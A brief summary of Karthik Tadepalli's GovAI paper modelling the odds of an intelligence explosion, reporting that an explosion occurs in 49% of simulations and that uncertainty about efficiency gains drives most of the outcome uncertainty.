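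Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) estimates the probability of an intelligence explosion. In its model, AI must become able to do more research tasks and to do each task with less compute, and fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. With compute and human labour fixed, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined.
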